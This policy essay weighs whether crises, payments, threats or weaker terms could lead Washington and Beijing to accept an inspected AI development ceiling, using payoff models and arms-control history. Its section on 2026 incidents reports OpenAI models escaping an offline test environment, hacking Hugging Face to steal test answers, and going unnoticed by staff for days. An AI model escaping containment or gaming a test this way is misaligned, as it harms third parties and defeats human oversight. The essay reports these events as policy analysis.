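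Waiting for better instruments also has drawbacks. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a training run at a fixed compute ceiling would be equivalent to one using nine times as much compute after two years, and 243 times as much after five. By then, equipment might let inspectors work without reading a company's code, but they would have many more small sites to worry about. Governments could limit these drawbacks by declaring their largest data centers while the research continued. Even a joint trial on a single rack in a third country would help each side judge whether the other's engineers could fool the equipment.

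## Could a crisis change what the powers accept?

A crisis could lead Washington or Beijing to accept terms it refuses today. But past crises have more often produced hotlines and reporting rules than foreign inspectors, and the AI incidents of 2026 have so far followed the same pattern. They probably helped get the two governments talking about AI, but they did not persuade Trump to limit it.

### How fear changes the bargain

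Supporters of the blueprints argue that governments refuse because of what leaders currently believe. Scher and colleagues think leaders would become willing to act if they understood the extreme risks. Plan A relies on a similar change in belief. In Astral Codex Ten's account, several "Mythos moments", a reference to an Anthropic model that is alarmingly good at hacking, convince American officials that events are out of control. Analysts warn them that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes joint rules. Beijing has similar fears and is also losing the race, so it agrees.

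Under the illustrative payoffs used earlier, a crisis could lead the leading country to prefer an inspected ceiling to racing. If it sees a 10 percent chance that racing ends in catastrophe, racing is worth 65.6 to it and the ceiling only 45. If a crisis raises that estimate to 25 percent, the value of racing falls to 38, and the country prefers the ceiling even though it dislikes the inspections as much as before.

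A smaller scare might change nothing, because the leader switches only when its estimate of the risk from racing passes about 21 percent. If the ceiling carried a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, roughly Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, the inspected ceiling would be worth about 23, and the leader would not switch until its estimate passed 33 percent. The fear would also have to last. If a few quiet years brought the estimate down to 15 percent, racing would be worth 56.4 and a risk-free ceiling only 45, so a leader that had accepted the ceiling would want to leave.

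An incident can also make winning look more valuable. Officials frightened by a model that breaks into well-defended computers also see what they could do to a rival with a better one. Suppose the crisis raised the value of winning from 100 to 150 and lowered the value of losing from 20 to −20. Even with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, racing would be worth 62 to the leader, which would still refuse the ceiling.

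Friedman calls Plan A's assumption an "awakening" theory of politics. He thinks Beijing might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that it controls, and he doubts that fear makes governments more capable. An alarmed president could order a national register of chips, but would still need an agency able to run it.

The example offers only a race or a treaty. A frightened government could instead supervise its own companies more strictly without admitting any foreigners, and Friedman thinks Beijing might prefer this. Stricter domestic rules would do nothing about a rival's laboratory, however, and Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that fully accepted their argument could not rely on domestic rules alone, but one that mainly feared hackers or reckless companies might think those rules were enough. To move leaders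 toward a treaty, a crisis would therefore have to make them fear superintelligence built abroad.

### What kind of crisis would help?

A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments but small enough that they can still act. It would help only if both governments drew the same lesson from it. Suppose an American company's model causes a disaster and Washington raises its estimate of the risk to 25 percent. Chinese officials might blame American carelessness, keep their own estimate at 10 percent and believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning the race. Racing would then be worth 51.2 to China, more than the 45 it would get from an inspected ceiling, so Beijing would refuse the ceiling just as Washington became willing to accept it.

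Both would also need to know who was responsible. If an unknown program shut down a Chinese port, Beijing might suspect the American military and invest more in its own cyber weapons. Proof that the program had escaped from a laboratory by accident would suggest a shared problem, but investigators might need weeks to find that proof, and Chinese officials might not believe American evidence.

Scher and colleagues warn against waiting for a disaster, because governments need to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Afterward, they would need more invasive measures to control how people use the system as well as what companies train. More chips would also have spread by then, perhaps to secret government sites. A late crisis could therefore make leaders more willing to accept inspectors but also require more inspection. If an intelligence explosion could begin in 2027, as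 Plan A's planners now forecast, there may be little time left for a warning to come early enough to help.

Finally, leaders would need a treaty text and a way to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues want a text ready for when leaders decide to act, and Astral Codex Ten argues that political change comes in crises and favors people with a plausible plan. The MIRI draft would give negotiators a start, although they would have to resolve its contradictions. Monitoring equipment would be harder to get in time. A president can approve a text overnight, but a network tap that is still being designed would take longer to finish and test, so a hurried treaty would have to rely more on inspectors.

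### What earlier crises produced

Three earlier crises led to new international agreements, but only one made inspections more intrusive.

| Crisis | Agreement | Time taken | More intrusive inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963; partial nuclear test ban, August 1963 | 8 and 9 months | No |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, 1991 | Additional Protocol for nuclear inspections, May 1997 | 6 years | Yes, mainly in countries without nuclear weapons |
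| Covid-19, early 2020 | World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 5 years | No |

During the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev waited hours for each other's messages, and the hotline directly addressed that delay. The two sides had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. Fear of war gave them a reason to compromise, but they finished quickly only after excluding underground tests from the ban, which avoided the need for inspection visits.

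The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis without inspectors on the ground. Khrushchev agreed that UN officials could check the removal of the missiles from Cuba, but Fidel Castro refused to let them in. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American ships and aircraft could photograph them. Cuba had blocked an inspection that both powers accepted, and Taiwan or another chip producer might be able to block inspections under an AI treaty in the same way.

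The crisis that led to the hotline also strengthened the Soviet case for catching up with the United States in nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders felt they had backed down partly because they had fewer, and by outside estimates their stockpile more than tripled by 1970, though they had planned some of that growth before the crisis. China might respond in the same way to a crisis that exposed an American lead in AI.

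Iraq better supports the argument that a crisis could change what the powers accept. For years, IAEA inspectors had checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb program in other buildings there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council forced it to admit inspectors almost anywhere, and they soon found the program. Governments could see who had cheated and what the earlier inspectors had missed.

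The IAEA began a major reform of its inspections in 1993, hoping to finish in two years, but it took four. Under the resulting protocol, inspectors can visit more kinds of site, often on 24 hours' notice, and take samples that reveal traces of secret nuclear work. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. The United States did so only in 2009, eighteen years after the discoveries in Iraq, and it kept its broad exclusion for national security sites.

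The nuclear powers could easily support the protocol because most of the new duties fell on other countries. An AI disaster caused by terrorists or a small state might likewise lead Washington and Beijing to demand inspections of everyone else's data centers, but it would give them much less reason to open their own.

Covid-19 shows that even an enormous disaster may not persuade major powers to accept intrusive inspections. WHO estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. In May 2021 an independent panel recommended giving WHO investigators short-notice access to outbreak sites. But the American and Chinese governments were blaming each other for the pandemic, and in July 2021 China rejected a plan to study its origins further, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

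The agreement that countries adopted four years later includes no such right of access. The crisis had increased resistance to cooperation as well as demand for it. The agreement expressly denies WHO the power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, because many people had come to see international health rules as a threat to national sovereignty. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025. Countries also left the hardest issue, how to share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, to an annex that they had to finish before anyone could sign.

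Chernobyl may be the closest precedent for what happened with AI in 2026. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, by which time Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that required prompt warning of nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries but did not give foreign inspectors access to reactors.

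### The incidents of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organizations access so they could repair their own systems. The company's restraint came with no offer from either government to limit the next model.

The Trump administration did try to learn more about such models before their release. An executive order created voluntary testing for some of them, but the AI industry's supporters delayed and weakened the order so that reviews would not hold up new products, according to CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026). The administration later reached another testing agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies but did not publish it. Government oversight may therefore have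 increased, but the agreement gives Beijing little reassurance because Chinese officials cannot read its terms.

The OpenAI incident in July came much closer to the warning shot that planners describe. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke out of an offline environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown method to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test and carried out tens of thousands of actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the incident for several days.

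Blame was unusually clear in this case, because OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible for the attack Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation. But the attacker and the victim were both private companies, and the American government could treat the matter as domestic. If the models had entered a Chinese bank, even a five-day wait to learn who was responsible could have been dangerous.

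At first Washington did little in public. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). Industry moved faster, but not toward limits on AI. Within a week, dozens of companies led by NVIDIA had concluded that defenders needed more AI and formed an alliance to develop open-source AI for defending computers. Many of them had also urged the government not to ban models that anyone can download.

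Perrigo cites a common estimate that openly available models are three to six months behind those that carried out the attack. On that estimate, a similarly capable model would become available for anyone to download sometime between October 2026 and January 2027. A government that wanted to stop this ability from spreading would therefore have had only a few months to act.

Senators responded in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that the senators were also reacting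 to an Anthropic researcher's recent resignation over safety.

Sanders's bill goes much further than anything the White House has supported, and it shows that an incident can make a development limit part of mainstream debate. But announcing a bill is easier than passing one, and ABC News notes that Congress did little after a bipartisan group of senators recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards in 2024. A domestic ban would also leave China free to continue, which is Trump's main objection to slowing down.

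On September 21, two months after OpenAI's announcement, Trump dismissed fears that AI would kill people and compared them to warnings about climate change, which he also considers false. He wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised not to stifle its growth. He said the Justice Department could rein companies in if necessary. Bessent told Congress that the threat of lawsuits would make AI companies safer.

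David Sacks, one of Trump's top advisers on AI, has defended light regulation by saying that China and other countries would not face the same restrictions. This is an argument against the US slowing down on its own, but it could equally support a treaty that bound both sides, and the president imagined in Plan A uses it to argue for one. Trump has instead treated Chinese competition as a reason to keep developing AI as fast as possible.

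The incident may still have affected diplomacy. In mid-September the Atlantic Council wrote that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi. The announcement of the channel for AI incidents followed less than two weeks later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) links the announcement to weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation.

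The channel came about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, while the hotline came eight months after the missile crisis. But Trump and Xi had other reasons to meet, and the press had reported plans for AI talks in July. The incident probably influenced what they discussed more than whether they talked. There is also little sign that both sides learned the same lesson from the summer's events, since Chinese state media attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear of losing its lead.

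By November 19 Trump's tone had softened slightly. He told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but still opposed strict rules, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The year's incidents seem to have led to more talks between governments and less public forms of testing at home, but Trump remained committed to rapid development throughout.

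### What the public wants

The American public is more worried about AI than its president is. In a poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points.

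*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. Competition with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down, therefore seems to matter less to the public than the risk he dismisses, which is losing control of AI. Some leaders of frontier AI companies had also called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up.

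These numbers would help a president who wanted to limit AI, particularly with Republican voters. They are much weaker evidence of support for an intrusive treaty. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want protection for truck drivers or tighter rules for OpenAI but still object to a Chinese inspector in an American data center.

Voters also have no obvious way to turn their worry into policy. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39 percent trusted neither party on the issue. The rest were split, with 23 percent trusting Democrats more and 21 percent trusting Republicans more. In the early 1980s, polls regularly found that about 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons. But President Ronald Reagan opposed it and continued his military buildup, though public pressure probably encouraged him to negotiate.

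The Chinese public appears to view AI much more favorably. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The survey is old for a subject that changes so quickly, and online samples in China overrepresent city dwellers. Still, Chinese leaders probably face less public pressure to slow AI down. Friedman notes that the Party sees AI as a way to manage social stability, so mass layoffs might alarm it more than a hacked American company. But Beijing could respond to layoffs by restricting automation at home, which would not require an agreement with Washington.

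## Could payments or other inducements buy acceptance?

Payments could persuade some countries that would otherwise refuse, but the largest payments would probably have to go in the opposite direction from those in Plan A. The United States leads in AI and is therefore harder to persuade than China, so China would have to compensate the United States. But China has little to offer that the United States would value as much as its lead.

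### What could each side offer?

The most obvious inducement the United States could offer China is easier access to advanced AI chips. It restricts sales of these chips to China, and it could relax the restrictions if China declared the chips it already has and moved them to monitored sites. Friedman, who rejects most of Plan A, thinks conditional relief from export controls could be worthwhile.

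Relief from chip export controls might also make verification easier. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the controls have probably made a deal less likely, because smuggling may have left chips in China that even the Chinese government can't find. Beijing could then want a deal but be unable to prove that it had no secret reserve of chips. He would either enforce the controls properly or drop them.

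China and the United States already trade concessions of this kind. In autumn 2025 China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both suspensions were for one year. In December 2025 Trump said NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. These trades were easy to make, probably because neither required a government to give up anything permanently.

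| Inducement | Who could offer it | Could the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States, to China | It could stop new sales, but delivered chips would keep working unless they had remote switches |
| Use of AI models online | Mainly American companies | Yes, almost at once |
| Model weights and algorithms | Mainly the United States, to China | No |
| A share of AI revenue | Either power | Yes, by ending the payments |
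| Security guarantees | Either power, to each other or to smaller countries | Yes, at a cost to its reputation |
| Concessions on tariffs, rare earths or Taiwan | Either power | Usually, though not always quickly |

It would take less to win over smaller countries. Scher and colleagues would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions if that failed. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give them data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. The post describes this as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, which may be true of most countries but not of those that make the chips.

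Concessions on unrelated disputes could be worth more to the two powers, but they are risky. Beijing would value an American retreat from Taiwan very highly. But American law commits Washington to making defensive weapons available to the island, and a retreat could give China control of the factories that make most advanced AI chips, and with them the lead in the race the concession was meant to stop. A Chinese promise not to use force against Taiwan would avoid that problem, though Washington would have to believe it.

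### Would Washington pay in research?

Plan A offers China shared research and time to catch up, the concessions that Friedman thinks Washington would find hardest to make. One reason for the difficulty, according to Forethought, is that the deal might collapse after the United States had made them. China would then keep the American algorithms and probably the latest chip technology, even if both countries destroyed their new data centers. If they didn't, China would also have far more compute relative to the United States than it has today. Forethought thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant, and fears that this would lead to a single global dictator. It still believes that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship, but it would like a version that better preserved the current balance of power.

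American AI companies would probably object too. Anthropic has argued that the United States should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Anthropic is not neutral, because Plan A would require it to publish its own secrets. But a president who wanted the plan would still need to overcome this argument in Congress, where the companies have influence.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that negotiators could adjust the terms. Americans who find the plan too generous could, for example, ask for a larger advantage in compute than it gives them. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies and already gets their methods. If so, Washington would give up less than it appears to by publishing the research. Publication would also be a poor inducement, because Beijing would already have the research.

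### When would a payment be large enough?

In the illustrative bargaining example, a payment from the follower could persuade the leader to accept a ceiling. Without a payment, the leader accepts only if *p*, the probability that racing ends in catastrophe, is above about 16 percent, while the follower accepts at any *p*. At a *p* of 10 percent, the ceiling leaves the leader 10.6 worse off than racing and the follower 32.6 better off. If the follower paid the leader 20, both would prefer the ceiling.

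The two countries' combined payoff is 120 − 320*p* from racing and 110 (55 each) from the ceiling. If they can transfer value freely, some payment will make the ceiling acceptable to both whenever its combined payoff is higher, which requires *p* to be above about 3 percent. If inspection lowers each side's payoff by 10, the ceiling's combined payoff falls to 90, and *p* must be above about 9 percent.

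In practice, the recipient of a payment usually gains less than the payer gives up. For example, a Chinese concession on rare earths might hurt China more than it helped the United States. The table shows what happens if the leader gains only half of what the follower gives up.

| Share of the payment's value that reaches the leader | *p* needed for a deal | *p* needed if inspection costs each side 10 |
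|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3% | 9% |
| Half | 8% | 14% |
| None (no payments possible) | 16% | 21% |

If both governments put the danger, *p*, at 2 percent, no payment works. The leader would want at least 25.3 to give up racing, and the follower would pay at most 21.7 to stop it. By their own estimates, they are better off racing, and negotiators can't change that by designing a better inducement.

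Even the higher figures in the table are optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that the two sides agree about who is ahead. If the leader still gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning but the follower gives itself 60 percent, the follower will pay less for a ceiling. The threshold with free transfers then rises from 3 percent to about 12 percent, or 18 percent with inspection costs.

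The two governments would also have to agree on a price. According to a summary from 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo argues for a large one because automating the whole economy would be worth roughly $40 trillion a year. But much of what a leader hopes to gain is not money. An American president who thinks superintelligence would bring lasting military superiority is unlikely to give that up for tariff cuts, and would worry that whatever China kept would make China stronger later.

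Negotiators could divide compute more easily than superiority. They could let the United States keep two or three times as many chips as China, adjusting the ratio until both accepted. In a similar bargain in 1922, Japan accepted a limit on its largest warships of three tons for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. In return, those countries promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. China might also accept an unequal ratio of chips for a time and then withdraw.

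Making the ceiling more valuable to both countries might work better. If it were worth 70 to each instead of 55, the leader would accept it without a payment at any *p* above about 8 percent. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument, that powerful AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. In Plan A's scenario, the dividend paid to each American rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These figures depend on extraordinary growth, but the argument supports a ceiling that permits very useful AI rather than MIRI's, which would leave much less to share.

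### What have past payments bought?

The best precedent for paying countries to join a treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India stayed out because they did not want to pay to replace cheap refrigerants. In 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

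According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025 and the fund had disbursed $3.90 billion. Developing countries phased out 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the harm each does to ozone. The fund therefore disbursed about $7,600 per weighted tonne. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) reports that the world has almost completely phased out nearly 100 such chemicals and their replacements.

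The Montreal Protocol shows that China will accept limits on its industry if others help pay for them. But factories could switch to safer chemicals, and countries didn't see refrigerants as a route to global dominance. The payments were also small. If AI brought in $40 trillion a year, it would bring in more in an hour than the protocol's fund has disbursed since 1991.

American funding to dismantle Soviet weapons is closer to the AI case in one respect, because it involved a rival's military power. Congress made up to $400 million available in 1991, and Washington spent roughly $8 billion over the next two decades. The money helped deactivate about 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. Moscow had already agreed to give up many of these weapons but lacked the money to dispose of them safely. The payments therefore helped it do something it largely wanted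 to do, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing currently wants to stop developing AI. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013.

Ukraine's experience is more discouraging. It had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. In 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American aid and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukraine could not get the warheads back.

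The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea also relied on future benefits. North Korea froze its plutonium program under international inspection. The United States promised to arrange two nuclear power plants by a target date of 2003 and to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was running. Congress was reluctant to pay, oil often arrived late, and workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had been secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. After American officials confronted it, the oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

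The agreement still froze the plutonium program for eight years, and the United States spent about $400 million on fuel oil. If an AI deal delayed superintelligence for eight years, MIRI would probably consider the money well spent. But the agreement's inducements did not make either side keep its promises.

China was a party to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, so Chinese officials know that Trump may cancel benefits an earlier president promised, even if the other side complies. Under the deal, Iran cut its enriched uranium stock by about 98 percent and removed roughly two-thirds of its installed centrifuges in exchange for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began exceeding them the following year and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, close to weapons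 grade.

### Who would trust a promise to keep paying?

A government that gives something up now for benefits later needs a reason to expect those benefits to continue. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, and its effect on an AI deal depends on the type of payment.

China could lose access to American chips whenever a president changed policy. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips Washington had cleared for export, apparently to support domestic suppliers and avoid dependence. Beijing would therefore concede less for chip access than the chips' performance might suggest. Shared research would be more dependable for China because it would keep the knowledge, but Washington could not take that knowledge back if China broke the deal. Each government would want to give something it could later withdraw, such as chip access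 or a promise, and receive something permanent.

*The IAEA Solution*, a game-theoretic paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), explains why sharing technology can work when offering money does not. In their model, the leader shares some discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The laggard has reason to doubt a promise of cash because the leader no longer needs to pay once the laggard has fallen far enough behind. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

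The model helps explain Plan A's offer to China, but it concerns a leader trying to keep a laggard out of the race. Here, Washington would also have to stop. If China had to pay the United States to stop, the commitment problem would be reversed. As Chinese companies caught up under Plan A, the American lead would disappear, and Beijing would lose its reason to keep paying. Washington would therefore want the whole payment at the start, but Beijing would want to pay in installments because the next American president might take the money and resume the race.

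Exchanging small concessions in stages would limit what either side could lose. Friedman recommends beginning with reversible concessions and narrow obligations. American companies could publish one batch of research after inspectors had confirmed one group of Chinese data centers, then wait for the next group to be confirmed before publishing more. China would keep each batch but lose future ones if it cheated. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and China made no progress of its own, losing access for two years would leave it needing nine times as much compute as the United States. In practice China would keep improving its methods, so the penalty would be smaller, especially if the deal had stopped both countries from developing better ones.

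In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the two countries should share the technology itself. They note that copying a model costs almost nothing, so either country could let the other catch up instantly. A simple promise to share would fail, because a government could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. They propose merging leading American and Chinese companies into one laboratory with enough money and talent to stay ahead of any secret rival. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's models.

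They would also divide the compute for running those models roughly equally, since a copy of the best model is of little use to a country with few chips. Forethought describes a ten-to-one American lead in compute. If that ratio also held for the chips used to run the models, the United States would have to hand over 45 percent of its own to make the two sides equal. This would solve much of the trust problem, but it would require Washington to give up both its algorithms and its lead in chips, so it would be even harder to get Washington to accept than Plan A.

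*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a different remedy for countries behind in AI, which might fear that a leader would stop sharing the benefits once it became much more powerful. Governments could build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. An agent that managed payments, for example, could refuse an order to withhold them. But each government would need proof that the other was using such agents and could not replace them with more obedient ones, which would give inspectors more to check.

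### Would threats work better?

A threat changes a bargain much as a payment does, but it makes refusal worse instead of making acceptance better. In the illustrative example, a threat that lowers the expected value of racing by 15 reduces the leader's threshold to about 8 percent, the same as a payment of 15 would.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this kind of threat already exists. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals could steal its plans, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply through the internet or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Unlike Plan A's mutual destruction of data centers, it requires no treaty. They think it could lead to inspections, because a country facing sabotage has reason to show its rivals that its data centers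 are only serving customers.

China would struggle to pay the United States enough to give up its AI lead, but it could threaten the data centers behind that lead for much less. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these sites would be hard to defend, since burying a large one could make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

The threat would have to frighten American leaders without making them more determined to win. Suppose it lowers the value of racing by 15 but also convinces them that China is too dangerous to be allowed to win, which raises the value of winning from 100 to 120. The leader's threshold is then 15 percent, almost unchanged. Washington might also see Chinese inspectors as scouts for the attack Beijing had threatened.

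History offers some support for this worry. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear weapons program. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. These were attacks, though, and a threat that no one carries out might provoke less resistance. The United States did persuade Beijing to accept inspections of Chinese companies' auditors by threatening to delist the companies. That threat was financial and had a deadline, and Beijing could end it by granting one specific kind of access. A threat to sabotage any AI project that looks too ambitious would be much vaguer, and a government that admitted inspectors could not be sure the threat would end.

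## Would weaker entry terms win acceptance and still limit AI?

Weaker terms would be much easier to accept, and the United States and China have already agreed to one, the channel for AI incidents. But the terms that raise the fewest objections also limit AI the least. Only one of the five main alternatives to the blueprints would restrain development directly, and it would work only for very large projects.

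### What critics would ask for instead

Friedman criticizes Plan A but thinks four of these terms could be worthwhile. The fifth, a limit that each country checks from outside, comes from Cold War arms control. It relies on national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence.

| Weaker term | Objection it mostly removes | Danger it leaves |
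|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Loss of secrets; foreign inspectors | A government can stay silent about a run, or announce it and go ahead |
| Managed access to declared civilian clusters | Exposure of military sites | Military and undeclared clusters |
| Shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities | A ceiling on development | Testers may find a danger only after the model exists |
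| Crisis hotline | Nearly all of them | Both countries can keep racing |
| Limits checked by national technical means alone | Foreign inspectors; loss of secrets | Small sites, and whatever large ones are computing |

Hotlines have the best record of acceptance. The United States proposed one to a disarmament committee in December 1962, and the Soviet Union agreed the following April, while other arms-control talks were making no progress, according to the Stanley Center (2020). Neither side had to give up a weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes confidence-building measures, a category that includes hotlines, as reducing risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits.

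Shared tests would be a slightly more demanding term. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, failed partly because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Since then, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic cofounder called the lab's results similar to his company's. Singer proposes that the two countries compare how they organize red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would not share their methods for extracting sensitive data or any specialist biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

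Singer rejects a grand bargain and would not ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, but Friedman is open to easing them conditionally. Even supporters of narrow cooperation disagree about whether China should get anything in return.

A test can also come too late. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) points out that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many machines, and that nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. If a Chinese model failed a shared test of whether it could help someone make biological weapons, Beijing could promise to delete it, but Washington could not verify that it had.

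Managed access to civilian clusters would give a rival firmer evidence. Inspectors could count the chips and, as Baker and colleagues suggest, compare each building with its plans to check for more chips in hidden rooms. IAEA inspectors do something similar at nuclear sites. But a government could still move forbidden work to a military data center.

Limits checked from outside would have to apply to something satellites can see, such as the size of a data center. Belfield cites a projection that by 2030 a company could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of power. If the two countries banned any site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, one permitted site would need about 63 years for that run at the speed the MIRI draft assumes, so the ban would be a real restraint.

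The ban would have gaps, though. If engineers learned to link 100 permitted sites efficiently, the run would take under eight months, and satellites can't detect the data passing through cables between buildings. More efficient chips would also increase a site's computing power without changing how it looked from space. And the ban would not enforce a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

### Do easy agreements achieve much?

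The United States and the Soviet Union relied on outside monitoring for their 1972 agreement on missile launchers. It froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, let the Soviet Union finish those under construction and did little to stop either side from improving its missiles. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes countries change what they would otherwise have done, and they use the 1972 agreement as an example of a shallow one.

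Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had found that countries usually obey treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. They accepted the finding but offered a less hopeful explanation, which was that they thought governments mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes. That could mean rehearsals are useless, or that the orchestra has switched to easier music.

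In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them. Both gain from lower tariffs, but as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each country would punish a violation for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

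By this reasoning, a rule on notifying training runs needs little enforcement because breaking it gains a country little, whereas a ceiling needs a great deal. AI may be an even harder case than tariffs. In the model, the victim can always retaliate later, but a country that secretly built superintelligence might be impossible to punish.

The main reply is *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013), which examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and treated depth as several separate features. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Provisions for assistance and for settling disputes attracted more members. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get countries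 to join.

For an AI treaty, this suggests dropping fewer of the checks and adding aid and a fair way to settle disputes, which Friedman also wants. But the study covers only treaties that governments negotiated, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardest problems may never lead to one. Monitoring a country's emissions is also much less sensitive than monitoring its most advanced computers. The blueprints depend more on two particular countries joining than on reaching 150 members, so a result about the number of members is only indirect evidence.

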